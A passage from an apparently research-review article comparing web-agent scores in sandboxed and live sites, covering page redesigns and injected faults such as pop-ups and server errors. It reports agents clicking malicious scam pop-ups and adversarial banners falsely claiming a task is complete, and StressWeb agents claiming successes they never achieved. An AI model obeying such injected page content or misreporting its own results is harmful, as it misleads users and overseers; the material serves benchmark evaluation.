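The two Fara models were trained differently. Fara-7B learned only from the open web, and its developers taught it never to take an irreversible step, such as submitting a payment, so it presumably stopped before finishing many sandboxed tasks. Fara1.5-9B practised on the six sandboxed sites, though not on the test tasks, and learned to take irreversible steps once the user approves. It scored 53 points higher than Fara-7B in the sandbox and 29 points higher on Online-Mind2Web.

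This makes the smaller models' gaps hard to interpret. Fara1.5-9B's positive gap could mean that live sites are harder for it, or that practice gave it an advantage on the sandboxed ones. Some of that practice probably carries over to live sites, since a model trained on replicas of live sites also improved on the originals. But without knowing how much, we can't separate the two explanations. GPT-5.4's gap is easier to interpret because the Fara team didn't train it on the six sites.

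### SynthAgent on WebArena and Online-Mind2Web

Practice in the sandbox also complicates the results that Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthAgent*. They had GPT-4.1 invent and carry out practice tasks on WebArena's five sites, then trained small open-weight models on the cleaned-up records. They tested the models with a 30-step limit on both WebArena and Online-Mind2Web, whose sites were not used for practice.

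Most of the agents scored higher live than in the sandbox when graded by WebJudge, Online-Mind2Web's automatic grader. GPT-4.1 scored 25.2% on WebArena and 27.0% live. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the small models, scored 8.8% on WebArena and 19.5% live before training. Training on WebArena's sites raised its score there by 12 points, to 20.8%, and its live score by about 4, to 23.3%. Its gap (sandbox score minus live score) therefore moved from −10.7 to −2.5 points.

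Wang and colleagues consider WebArena the harder test because its tasks often require an account, which leads to more complex operations. The sandbox normally supplies the login, so the extra difficulty probably comes from what the agent must do afterwards, such as changing a project's settings or managing a store's products. Live benchmarks leave out much of this work.

This explanation is plausible, but the negative gaps themselves depend on the grader. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 judge the live runs:

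| Agent | WebArena | Live, WebJudge | Live, GPT-4.1 as judge | Live, GPT-5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 27.0% | 28.0% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 8.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 20.8% | 23.3% | 31.7% | 15.7% |

With GPT-5.1 as the judge, all three agents do worse live than in the sandbox. The trained model's live score is twice as high when GPT-4.1 is the judge. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 generated the model's training examples and may give higher scores to output that resembles its own. GPT-4.1 is also the only judge that ranks the trained model above GPT-4.1.

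The test is also too small to show whether the agents score higher on the live web or in the sandbox. The WebArena percentages for GPT-4.1 and the trained model are consistent with a sample of 226 tasks, which gives the gaps a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points. Under WebJudge, neither agent's live score clearly differs from its sandbox score.

### One model with four ways of reading pages

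An agent's gap can also depend on how its harness presents the web. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna, with up to 50 turns per task. The sandboxed test was 789 tasks from WebArena Verified, and the live test was 420 questions from WebWalkerQA, in which an agent starts at a given web address and searches that site for the answer.

Fetch-then-Explore saves each page's text to a file and searches the files for relevant passages. CLI-Anything Browser gives the model command-line tools for inspecting a page's accessibility tree. A hybrid agent combines web search, an ordinary browser and saved files. The team's own interface converts each page into a list of facts and available actions, and labels connect the two. For example, if the model finds the words "Set status", it also gets a reference to the action that opens the status menu.

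| Agent | WebArena Verified | WebWalkerQA (live) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch-then-Explore | 26.4% | 63.6% | −37.2 |
| CLI-Anything Browser | 57.5% | 58.8% | −1.3 |
| Hybrid | 57.8% | 59.0% | −1.2 |
| Kim and colleagues' interface | 67.9% | 67.1% | 0.8 |

Fetch-then-Explore has by far the largest gap because it reads cleaned-up text, which often leaves out buttons and input fields. That does little harm when the task is to find a fact, but many WebArena tasks require the agent to fill in a form or change a setting. The live questions involve more reading and less clicking, so someone who tested only this agent might wrongly conclude that live sites are much easier than sandboxed ones.

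For the other three agents, the gap is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The two benchmarks involve different kinds of work, so this result doesn't show that the live web had no effect on those agents. Kim and colleagues also left out live questions whose source pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer. Including them would have lowered the live scores.

### What these comparisons can attribute to the live web

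When the same agent is tested in both settings, a better model can't explain a gap in its scores. The gap could still come from differences in the tasks or graders, or from the agent's familiarity with the sandbox, and any of these can have a larger effect than the one the comparison is meant to measure.

A negative gap is especially easy to misread. Suppose an agent would complete 95% of a live benchmark's tasks on a perfect frozen copy of the sites, but blocking and pop-ups on the live sites reduce this to 85%. If the same agent scores 79% on an unrelated sandboxed benchmark, its gap is −6 points even though live conditions lowered its score by 10. GPT-5.4's results refute the claim that agents always score lower on live sites, but they don't rule out a similar loss.

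Comparing two agents' gaps on the same pair of benchmarks cancels out the difference in difficulty only if that difference affects both agents equally. The effects can be very unequal. Among Kim and colleagues' agents, moving to the live questions raised one agent's score by 37 points and barely changed the others' scores.

WebChoreArena therefore offers the best estimate so far for capable agents, a loss of roughly a third on laborious tasks. This figure more likely overstates the live web's effect than understates it, because outdated answers would widen the gap, as would a lack of site tips in the live runs. The difficulty of the live tasks could have widened or narrowed the gap. WebShop's much smaller gaps don't contradict the estimate, since its translator removed most of what makes live pages difficult.

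A better experiment would use the same tasks, harness and grader in both settings, and have people attempt the tasks in both. It would also record why each live run failed, to distinguish blocked visits from errors such as miscounts. For an agent that completes around 40% of tasks, measuring the gap to within 5 points would take about 740 tasks in each setting if the two sets were unrelated. Using the same tasks in both would require fewer, because each task's results could be compared directly. If the outcome differed between the settings on one task in five, about 300 tasks would be enough.

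Outsiders would struggle to run such a test on some commercial agents. The Tokyo team tried to run OpenAI's Operator on WebChoreArena and gave up because it couldn't establish a secure connection to the sandbox. Building faithful copies of live sites is also slow. A faster approach is to stay inside the sandbox, keep the tasks as they are, and alter one feature of the pages at a time.

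## How much does a changed page design lower success?

In two controlled experiments, a different design of the same website lowered agents' average success rate by a little over a fifth, even though the tasks were still possible. Some agents lost about a tenth of their score and others more than half. Neither experiment included the strongest current models, so how much they would lose is uncertain.

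Websites change their layout, wording and page structure over time, and this interface drift can lower a live score in two ways. The agent may have a weakness that makes it fail at a task a person could still do, for example because the search box has moved. The task may also expire, regardless of the agent's ability, because the product it asks for is gone or the answer key is out of date.

### How expired tasks inflate the loss

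Expired tasks can exaggerate the drop in an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 live tasks and, a year later, completes 48, a drop of 12 points. But 12 of the tasks have expired, including 7 that the agent used to complete. On the 88 tasks that are still possible, it went from 53 successes to 48, or from 60.2% to 54.5%, a drop of 5.7 points.

If a share *e* of the tasks has expired and the agent completes a share *s* of the rest, its score is *s*(1 − *e*). With 12% of tasks expired, even an agent unaffected by redesigns will seem to lose about 12% of its score.

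Researchers can avoid this problem by running the sites themselves. They can then change the design, keep the content fixed, and check that every task still has a solution.

### The same tasks on six designs

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) built three sandboxed sites and gave each one six interchangeable designs. The sites are an encyclopedia with articles from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site with articles from Wikinews, and a shop with WebShop's catalogue of about 1.18 million Amazon products. The first five designs imitate successive eras of the web. For the encyclopedia, they run from Wikipedia's 2001 look to its current one. The sixth is a minimal design, which in the shop is WebShop's original interface.

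The tasks and content are the same in every design. One task is to count the sound bars that cost less than $150, and another is to order a small black player for mini vinyl records and report the confirmation code. The agents attempted 103 goals on each design, three times each. (The benchmark has another 128 goals for training.)

People completed 97.1% of the test goals on every design. The rate is the same across designs partly because participants first tried each goal on one randomly chosen design, then retried only the failed and harder goals on all six. Still, the high rate shows that nearly all the tasks remained possible, so expired tasks can't explain the agents' failures.

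The designs differ in page structure and layout as well as colour and style. The average shop page has between 4 and 35 links, buttons and fields, depending on the design, and its accessibility tree is four times as long in one design as in another. The encyclopedia's page structure varies much less. Some designs also move or hide controls. The 2001 encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page, and the modern news site hides the search box until the agent clicks an icon.

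Ishmam and Marino tested six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each read the pages as HTML or as an accessibility tree, and the three models that can process images also tried screenshots, both plain and labelled. Llama-3.1-8B completed almost no tasks without training. The table's third column averages the other five models' results across HTML and accessibility trees.

| Design | Wikipedia era it imitates | Text, average of ten set-ups | Qwen3-VL-8B, HTML | Qwen3-VL-8B, labelled screenshots |
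|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2001 | 21.0% | 27.8% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2002–03 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 2003–04 | 20.1% | 22.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 2005–22 | 22.1% | 24.6% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 2023–25 | 18.0% | 20.4% | 14.2% |
| 6 | None (minimal) | 22.9% | 27.2% | 21.0% |

Comparing designs 6 and 5 is the most useful way to estimate the gap between sandboxed and live sites. Design 6 is plain, like many sandboxed sites, while design 5 imitates current sites. The text-reading agents' average was about 5 points lower on design 5, a relative drop of 22%. The tasks, models, harness and grader were the same, so this is close to a direct measurement of how much a modern design lowers these agents' success.

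All ten text set-ups did worse on the modern design than on the minimal one. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same goals. Some of the drop may come from pop-up adverts in the modern shop rather than from its layout.

Ishmam and Marino put more weight on the difference between each agent's best and worst designs. This difference was between 4.5 and 8.1 points for the ten text set-ups. But with 309 attempts per design, an agent with a true success rate of 23% on every design would show an average difference of up to about 6 points through luck alone. The differences are therefore weak evidence that page design affects any single text-reading agent.

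Their flip rate has a similar weakness. It is the share of goals that an agent solves on at least one design but fails on another, and it was 75% for one small text-reading model. They interpret a flip as a failure that the design caused, but an agent that had a 50% chance of solving each goal, whatever the design, would flip on 97% of goals if it tried each design once.

### Screenshots and page code

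With labelled screenshots, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate ranged from 2.6% on the oldest design to 21.4% on the fourth, a wider gap than chance can explain. With HTML, its range was only 7.4 points. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a site's appearance changes more than its underlying code. When the search box was at the bottom of the page, for example, several image-reading agents never found it and kept clicking on things that weren't buttons or links.

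Screenshots don't make every agent this fragile. Gemma-3-12B's scores varied by 7.4 points with labelled screenshots, about the same as with HTML, and by only 2.6 points with plain screenshots.

Qwen3-VL-8B also lost the most on designs from the early 2000s, which an agent will rarely come across now. Between the minimal and modern designs, it lost 6.8 points with either labelled screenshots or HTML. The relative drop was larger with screenshots (32% against 25%) because the starting score was lower. TimeWarp is therefore only weak evidence that reading page code is safer for the kind of redesign agents are likely to meet.

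### Practice on a single design

Agents that train on one design can get worse at using others. Ishmam and Marino had GPT-5 complete the training tasks with the help of human-checked plans, then trained smaller models to imitate its runs. Qwen3-4B's results, using the accessibility tree, were:

| Training | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
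| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Design 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design raised the model's score on that design by one point but roughly halved its score on the modern one. An evaluator who tested the model only on the oldest design would have missed the drop.

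The model trained on five designs did much better, averaging 31.2% on those designs and scoring 29.7% on the sixth, which it had never seen. Much of its advantage could come from having roughly five times as many training examples, but the small drop on the unseen design suggests that training on varied designs helps an agent handle a redesign.

### Software updates and saved procedures

Some agents save procedures from earlier tasks and reuse them. For example, an agent that has worked out how to create a project on a code-hosting site might store the sequence of clicks as a skill. Reusing the skill saves time as long as the site stays the same.

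*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how such agents perform when a site changes. It has 355 tasks on self-hosted copies of GitLab, the e-commerce platform Magento and the publishing system WordPress. Each agent learned its skills on one version of a site, then attempted matching tasks on that version and on one with a different release or theme. Menus, routes and controls could move, but the goal, the items involved, the functions needed and the test of success stayed the same. The researchers checked by hand that every task could be completed in each condition.

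A further change altered the layout and page code of both versions without removing anything the task needed. It affected the signals that a program uses to locate a button or field, such as its attributes or its position in the page's structure. (A third kind of change, in which pop-ups block the agent, is a temporary fault and not a redesign.)

The team compared four methods of reusing experience, with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the underlying models. AWM gives the agent written workflows, while the other three save procedures that the agent can run.

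| Method | Original version | Original, altered code | Changed version | Changed version, altered code | Relative drop, original to changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1% | 43.4% | 41.3% | 37.7% | 18% |
| ASI | 53.7% | 48.8% | 41.8% | 33.2% | 22% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 43.5% | 41.2% | 32.7% | 12% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 28.8% | 17.8% | 13.9% | 49% |
| Average | 46.4% | 41.1% | 35.5% | 29.4% | 23% |

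Moving to the changed version lowered success by an average of 10.9 points. Altering the page code on the original version lowered it by 5.3 points, and the two changes together lowered it by 17.1.

An obvious explanation is that the saved procedures broke. A procedure that looks for a button by its identifier in the page code will find nothing if an update renames the identifier. Software testers have the same problem with recorded test scripts. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that these scripts break mostly because page elements have new identifiers or positions, and less often because a function has disappeared.

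But the agents used their saved procedures too rarely for this to explain most of the loss. On the changed sites, ASI called about 10 procedures per 100 tasks, and 13.5% of the calls failed. That's one or two failed calls per 100 tasks, while success fell by about 12 tasks per 100. The failure rate doesn't count any procedures that ran without an error but did the wrong thing. Even so, most of ASI's losses probably came from ordinary steps that the model chose itself.

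The main comparison doesn't include an agent without saved skills, so it can't show whether reusing experience makes agents more fragile. The changed pages might also be harder to use as well as unfamiliar, and both could contribute to the 23% drop. Checking that a solution exists doesn't rule out added difficulty, and the team didn't measure how well people did on the two versions.

Altering the page code may matter less for some models. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini alone, ASI scored 52.8% on the original version and 53.0% with altered code, but on the changed version, altering the code lowered its score from 42.8% to 34.3%. The agent may have relied on its experience of the original site when some of the usual signals were missing, but had less relevant experience to use on the changed version.

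Chen and colleagues also tried a fix called MPCR, which keeps the saved skills but checks whether each proposed action can work on the current page before choosing one. It raised GPT-5 mini's success from 34.3% to 37.2% on the changed version with altered code, but by only half a percentage point on the changed version without it. On pages without pop-ups, the largest gain was on the original site with altered code, where success had not fallen. MPCR seems to help agents choose better actions in general but do little to reduce the loss from an update.

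### Themes, languages and longer text

TimeWarp and SkillShift-Bench change many features of a page at once, so they can't identify which one caused a failure. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) changed one kind of feature at a time. They built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, and ran seven agents more than 10,000 times in total on 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. Four variations changed the apps' appearance, with different colour themes or a hard-to-read font. The other four changed the content, with longer descriptions, misleading descriptions, German text, or adversarial text such as a banner claiming that the task was already complete.

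In the paper, the small model Kimi-VL succeeded 63% of the time with one variation and 4% with another. This gap is a poor estimate of how much a redesign lowers success. Kimi-VL did worst with German or adversarial text, which are changes of content, and a redesign would seldom switch a site's language or add a message intended to mislead the agent. The model's results also leave out any task it never completed under any variation.

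The changes in appearance are closer to ordinary website drift. UI-TARS, an agent that sees only screenshots, did noticeably worse with a dark theme and got stuck repeating actions nearly twice as often. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that low contrast may be responsible. Higher screen resolution usually helped UI-TARS but hurt it with the dark theme. The other agents didn't show the same overall drop, so evaluators can't assume that one theme is harder for every agent.

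Qwen2.5-VL opened an app unrelated to the task in 40% to 45% of runs when the descriptions were long or adversarial, compared with 3% with the default content. A more detailed page gives an agent more irrelevant material to sort through, even if the buttons don't move. Kimi-VL handled long descriptions better. German text improved some models' results and lowered others'.

Larger models were sensitive too. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate for sending a message ranged from 20% to 75% across the variations, and GPT-4o's from 0% to 42%. Each range comes from a single task, and both models are now old. D'Oro and colleagues note that the OpenApps apps are purpose-built and lack the full functions of commercial products, so these effects may differ in size on real sites.

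In OpenApps, results for three of the seven agents varied more than twice as much across all versions of the pages as within a single version. So repeating a sandbox test on the same pages will make a score look more reliable than it is for a site with a different theme or longer text.

### How quickly live tasks expire

Tasks on live sites also expire, at an uncertain rate. One count found that 12% of Mind2Web's tasks had expired after one year, and another found that nearly half had expired after two. At a constant 12% a year, only 23% would have expired after two years. The two counts probably differ in which tasks they sampled or what they treated as expired, so neither gives a reliable rate for live benchmarks in general.

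Expired tasks could lower scores substantially at either rate. On an unmaintained benchmark, an agent that completes 60% of valid tasks would score about 53% if 12% of the tasks had expired, and just over 30% if nearly half had. The second drop would be larger than any average loss in TimeWarp or SkillShift-Bench.

A page redesign can also make a grader outdated even when the task is still valid. If the grader expects a click on a particular button and the site replaces that button with a menu, it will fail an agent that completes the task through the menu. Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in *WebCanvas* by scoring "key nodes", the steps an agent must take whichever route it follows. They used this approach for Mind2Web-Live, a set of 542 tasks on 69 live sites.

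Where possible, the grader identifies a key node from the web address, because a layout change is less likely to alter the address than the position of a button. For a task to filter used cars by price, for instance, it might check that the results page's address contains the right price limit, regardless of whether the agent used a slider or typed the number.

Grading by web address protects the score from some redesigns, but a site can also change its addresses. Some steps don't change the address, so the grader still has to check for an action on a particular page element. No scoring method can fix a task if the site has removed the page or product it depends on.

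In *PersonaTrail*, Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) check for expired tasks before each round of testing. Their benchmark has 2,524 requests on 317 live sites. For example, the agent may have to find a book in the user's favourite genre, which it must work out from the user's browsing history. Each request comes with recordings of successful visits to the site.

The maintenance process has four stages:

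1. A program replays the recorded clicks and typing, without using a language model. If at least three replays reach the right final pages, the task stays in the benchmark.
2. If fewer than three work, a capable language model attempts the task with the target spelled out. The task stays if the model can complete it by another route.
3. If the model also fails, the team looks for a replacement target, such as another book in the same genre.
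4. If there is no suitable replacement, the team excludes the task and publishes its number with the next dated version of the benchmark.

The first two stages roughly separate the two effects of drift. A task that fails the replay but passes the model's check can still be done, but the page has changed, while a task that fails both has probably expired. Publishing the share of tasks in each group after every round would give a regular estimate of how fast sites change and how fast tasks expire.

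The second stage uses an agent to decide which tasks are possible. If a redesign makes a task too hard for that agent, the process may exclude or replace it even though a person could still do it. The benchmark would then lose some of the tasks that drift harmed most, and later scores would understate the damage. Having a person review the tasks that fail both checks would reduce this risk.

None of these experiments reran a fixed agent on the same live tasks over months, which would be the most direct way to measure the effect of drift. Yang and colleagues repeated their live tests three times with two models, and the standard deviations between runs were at most 1.4 points. They were measuring ordinary variation between runs, but their result shows how large a change would need to be before an evaluator could attribute it to drift.

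Ishmam and Marino consider long-term live testing essentially impractical. A site can go years without a meaningful redesign, and in the meantime answers change and the site may add stronger defences against bots. PersonaTrail's checks would help with the changing answers. An evaluator would also need an open-weight model and a saved copy of the harness, since a company can update or withdraw a hosted model between tests. Running the same agent on a frozen copy of each site would then show whether a fall in its live score came from the site or from an unnoticed change in the test set-up.

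## How much do pop-ups, slow pages and server errors lower success?

How much a temporary fault lowers success depends heavily on how the agent reacts. In tests with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, web agents lost 14% to 43% of their successes when researchers added everyday disturbances such as pop-ups and delays. An older agent's success rate fell from 42% to 2% when it encountered network errors, then returned to 41% when its prompt included an instruction to refresh the page.

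Unlike a redesign, these faults pass. A person closes the pop-up or reloads the page, and the site then works as before.

### Changing one condition at a time

Fault injection means adding errors, delays or pop-ups to an otherwise stable test. The agent attempts the same tasks with and without the fault, under the same grader and step limit. If slow pages are the only change, they are the only plausible cause of any drop in success larger than the usual variation between runs. Comparing WebArena with WebVoyager can't isolate the effect of slow pages, because the tasks, sites and graders differ too.

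This shows how much harm a fault does when it occurs, but the effect on a live score also depends on how often it occurs. If a share *f* of tasks includes the fault, and the agent loses a share *d* of its successes on those tasks, its overall score falls by about *f* × *d* in relative terms. A fault that removes 70% of successes would lower the overall score by only 3.5% if it affected one task in 20.

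### WAREX's network and server errors

*WAREX*, by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, presents a proxy for adding faults to existing benchmarks. This program passes traffic between the agent's browser and the website. Because web traffic is usually encrypted, the proxy keeps one secure connection to the browser and another to the site, and decrypts the pages in between. It can then delay a page or replace it with an error message. It requires no changes to the agent or the site, so it works on live sites as well as sandboxed ones.

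The team tested three kinds of fault:

- **Network errors:** the proxy waits 10 seconds and then shows an error page in place of the real one.
- **Server errors:** the browser receives error code 500, which normally means that something has gone wrong on the site's server.
- **JavaScript delays:** the scripts that make a page interactive arrive 10 seconds late, so some buttons and images are missing or broken.

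In each case, the team expected a capable agent to refresh the page, as a person would. An evaluator can apply a fault to a particular address, to the first visit or every *k*th visit, or to a set number of randomly chosen visits. The paper doesn't state which schedule was used in the main tests with network and server errors.

All three agents in the main tests ran on GPT-4o. The SteP agent attempted 660 WebArena tasks (all but the map tasks), and the agents supplied with REAL and WebVoyager attempted every task in their own benchmarks. The baseline in this table comes from running each benchmark through the proxy with no faults. The refresh prompt, which the paper labels "Fixed", is an added instruction to reload the page after an error.

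| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager (live sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, refresh prompt | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, refresh prompt | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

Without the refresh prompt, network errors lowered success by 70% to 95% in relative terms, and server errors by 29% to 58%. WebVoyager's baseline comes from live sites, so it already includes any natural faults, and the injected faults were added to those.

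The success rate on WebVoyager was 2% higher with JavaScript delays than without them. WebVoyager's live sites load many scripts, so delaying five requests per task made little difference. WebArena and REAL have fewer scripts, and each delay affected agents more on those benchmarks.

The effect of slow pages also varied with the software that controlled the browser. The WebArena and REAL agents used Playwright, and their results got noticeably worse when delays exceeded 5 seconds. WebVoyager's agent used Selenium, and its results declined only when delays exceeded 30 seconds. Some of the harm from slow pages may therefore come from this software rather than from the model's decisions.

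### Why refreshing helped some agents more than others

WebVoyager's harness sends the agent to Google when it meets an error or a CAPTCHA. This is a reasonable response to a server error, because the agent can often continue from there, and server errors lowered its success by only 12 points. Going to Google doesn't help if the connection seems to be down.

WAREX suggests that the agent recognised this and reported the task as impossible. But with network errors, the average run grew from 17.1 to 24.4 steps, out of a maximum of 30, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The agent apparently kept trying things that didn't work.

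The refresh prompt tells the agent to reload the page after slow loading, a timeout or a server error, and not to use Google. This corrects the habit of turning to Google that the harness had given WebVoyager's agent. With the prompt, the agent's success rate recovered to 41%, and its runs were only about one step longer than runs without faults, so the typical run may have met a single fault that one refresh cleared. Almost all of the 40-point drop therefore came from the agent's reaction to the error and was avoidable.

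The prompt was less effective on WebArena, where it recovered about two-fifths of the successes lost to network errors and half of those lost to server errors. SteP's runs with network errors averaged 3.2 steps without the prompt and 6.4 with it, compared with 12.6 when there was no fault. Even with the prompt, SteP probably gave up early on many tasks.

Of REAL's 112 tasks, the agent completed 19 when there were no faults, 5 with network errors, and 4 with network errors and the refresh prompt. The prompt stopped the agent from giving up, since its average run lengthened from 6.3 steps to 19.0, about the same as without faults, but the agent didn't complete more tasks.

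The paper doesn't explain why. Agents may not have followed the instruction consistently. Given the same prompt, another model, Qwen2.5-VL, reloaded pages 90 times in the server-error test but only twice in the network-error test. The fault may also have returned after a refresh, or refreshing may have used up too many of the 25 steps allowed. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of what happened after each reload.

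An agent that refreshes at the wrong moment can also cause problems that these tests don't measure. For example, reloading a page after pressing "Pay" could place a second order, so a good agent would first check whether the order had gone through.

### Malicious pop-ups

WAREX also tests agents with a scam pop-up that offers free bitcoin and has a large green "accept" button leading to a prank website. On REAL's 112 tasks, GPT-4o clicked the button 109 times, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 110 times and Qwen2.5-VL 97 times. Some agents then tried to continue the original task on the prank site, including one that typed "laptop" into the site's search bar.

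These results can't show how much ordinary pop-ups lower success, because the study focused on the malicious pop-up and reported clicks, not completed tasks. The team found that agents typically dealt correctly with harmless pop-ups that had a close button. According to a summary in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), a 2024 experiment found that agents clicked 86% of adversarial pop-ups, which reduced task success by 47%.

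Newer models fall for pop-ups much less often. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark with an attacker that adapts to its target, GPT-4o engaged with malicious pop-ups 83.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 75.8%, compared with 5.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-5.1 was already resistant to distracting pop-ups in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), but it consistently failed to notice when a shop redirected it to another domain or changed a price. WAREX's click rates of 87% to 98% are therefore out of date for the best models.

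### Ordinary pop-ups and clicks that fail

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary interruptions and a wider range of models. The researchers had a coding agent build 10 working websites, including a shop, a calendar and a ride-hailing service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Eight models attempted every task on the clean sites and again under each of six disturbances. The models could see the page's code, the current screenshot and the previous two, and had up to 100 steps.

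Two of the disturbances resemble temporary faults on live sites. In one, pop-ups with varying messages and buttons interrupt the task. In the other, each click or text entry has a 35% chance of failing. Two more make the page harder to read, one by rotating and moving its elements and the other by adding hidden and decoy elements to its code. The last two make some buttons require a double click, but only one includes a notice explaining this.

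The score is the share of checkpoints an agent passes, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. The table shows the average score across the eight models.

| Condition | Checkpoints passed | Relative drop | Agents' average steps | People's average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9% | – | 62 | 7.0 |
| Hidden and decoy code | 49.8% | 7% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Failed clicks and typing | 46.1% | 14% | 67 | 10.3 |
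| Rotated and moved elements | 45.8% | 15% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 20% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Double clicks, with notice | 31.3% | 42% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Double clicks, no notice | 26.2% | 51% | 91 | 7.7 |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition, so the disturbances didn't make any tasks impossible. Pop-ups lowered all eight models' scores, by 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and up to 28% for GPT-5.2. Haiku's score fell the least even though it had the lowest score without disturbances, so stronger agents aren't necessarily more robust.

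The failed clicks did surprisingly little harm given how many there were. If 35% of actions fail and a person retries each one until it works, a seven-step task should take 10.8 steps (7/0.65). The students took 10.3. Many agents seem to have retried too. The share of runs in which an agent repeated exactly the same action rose from 58% on the clean sites to 83% when clicks could fail, where repeating an action is often the right response.

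Repetition was much less useful when a button needed a double click. About 96% of those runs included repeated actions, and one agent performed the same action 92 times in a row. Agents also claimed to have completed tasks when they hadn't, even on the clean sites. In the worst condition, they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. The double-click tests help show whether agents can learn an unfamiliar rule, but few live sites work this way, so including them in an average would exaggerate the effect of ordinary faults.

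A fault can lower a checkpoint score by less than it lowers the success rate. Suppose a task has five checkpoints and the agent has a 90% chance of passing each, independently of the others, so it completes the whole task 59% of the time. If a fault lowers that chance to 80%, the checkpoint score falls by 11% in relative terms, but the success rate falls to 33%, a relative drop of 44%. Real checkpoints aren't independent, because an agent that never finds the right page will fail all the later ones. The true difference is therefore probably smaller, but the 20% drop from pop-ups still isn't directly comparable with WAREX's results.

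### Results with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8

Everyday disturbances also lower the success rates of web agents built on 2026 models. For *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saved working copies of pages from sites such as Amazon, the BBC and YouTube, then added disturbances such as consent banners, autoplaying videos, delays and misleading labels. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks, all within the 10-step limit.

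Five agents attempted 172 web tasks, each in a clean and a disturbed version. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the other four ran on GPT-5.5. Each agent had three attempts at each version, and GPT-5.5 judged whether at least one had succeeded.

All five agents did worse with the disturbances. The success rate of the best agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. WebVoyager's agent had the largest relative drop, 42.9% (from 31.3% to 17.9%), and OpenManus had the smallest, 13.8%. All three used GPT-5.5, so the harness can evidently make a large difference to how well the same model copes, and a newer model doesn't automatically fix an older agent's weaknesses.

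Giving each agent three attempts probably hides some of the harm. An agent with a 60% chance of completing a task on each attempt will succeed at least once in three attempts 93.6% of the time. If a disturbance reduces the chance to 40%, that figure falls to 78.4%. The relative drop is 16% over three attempts but 33% for a single one. The single-attempt drop is more relevant to a customer asking an agent to book a table, who usually wants it to work the first time.

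The 10-step limit might inflate the measured loss, and a higher limit could remove some of it. Closing a banner uses a step, so an agent that needs nine steps on the clean page may run out after two interruptions.

Timing disturbances, such as delays and interruptions, reduced success by an average of 35.3% in relative terms, compared with 16.0% for visual disturbances, which include consent banners. But these averages also cover two phone agents, and the timing category includes incoming phone calls and phone notifications, which reduced success to zero. The effect of slow web pages alone may therefore be well below 35%.

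Safety also fell, which success rates alone would not show. Claude Computer Use avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of its runs on clean pages but only 78.6% of those with disturbances. An unsafe action in these tests might be clicking a deceptive element that leads to a page with a message that the agent has been hijacked.

### WebForge's built-in noise

The WebForge benchmark builds pop-ups, consent dialogs and network delays into its websites. On one wedding-venue booking site, a cookie banner appears one second after the page loads, and an offer of a private tour appears over the page after 5 to 15 seconds. The agent that checked whether the task was possible closed the offer, accepted the cookies and completed the booking in 24 steps.

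Yuan and colleagues don't report how scores vary with the amount of noise, or how agents score on noise-free copies of the sites, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much the noise lowers success. One of their difficulty scales counts pop-ups together with forms and buttons. Gemini 3 Pro's score falls from 84.0% to 65.0% between the lowest and highest levels of that scale, but longer forms could easily explain the drop.

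Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of the tasks with the noise present, so removing it could raise the score by at most 24.1 points. The effect is probably much smaller, since many failures must come from the charts, calculations and long sequences of pages that make the tasks difficult.

Yuan and colleagues also removed one kind of interruption. The first version of the booking site reported form errors in the browser's built-in alert boxes. Many agents' software can't dismiss these boxes, which would have made the task impossible for them, so Yuan and colleagues replaced the alerts with ordinary text on the page. This was sensible for a benchmark in which every task must be solvable, but a live site can still use alert boxes, and an agent that can't close them will get stuck.

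### How much of this would happen on live sites?

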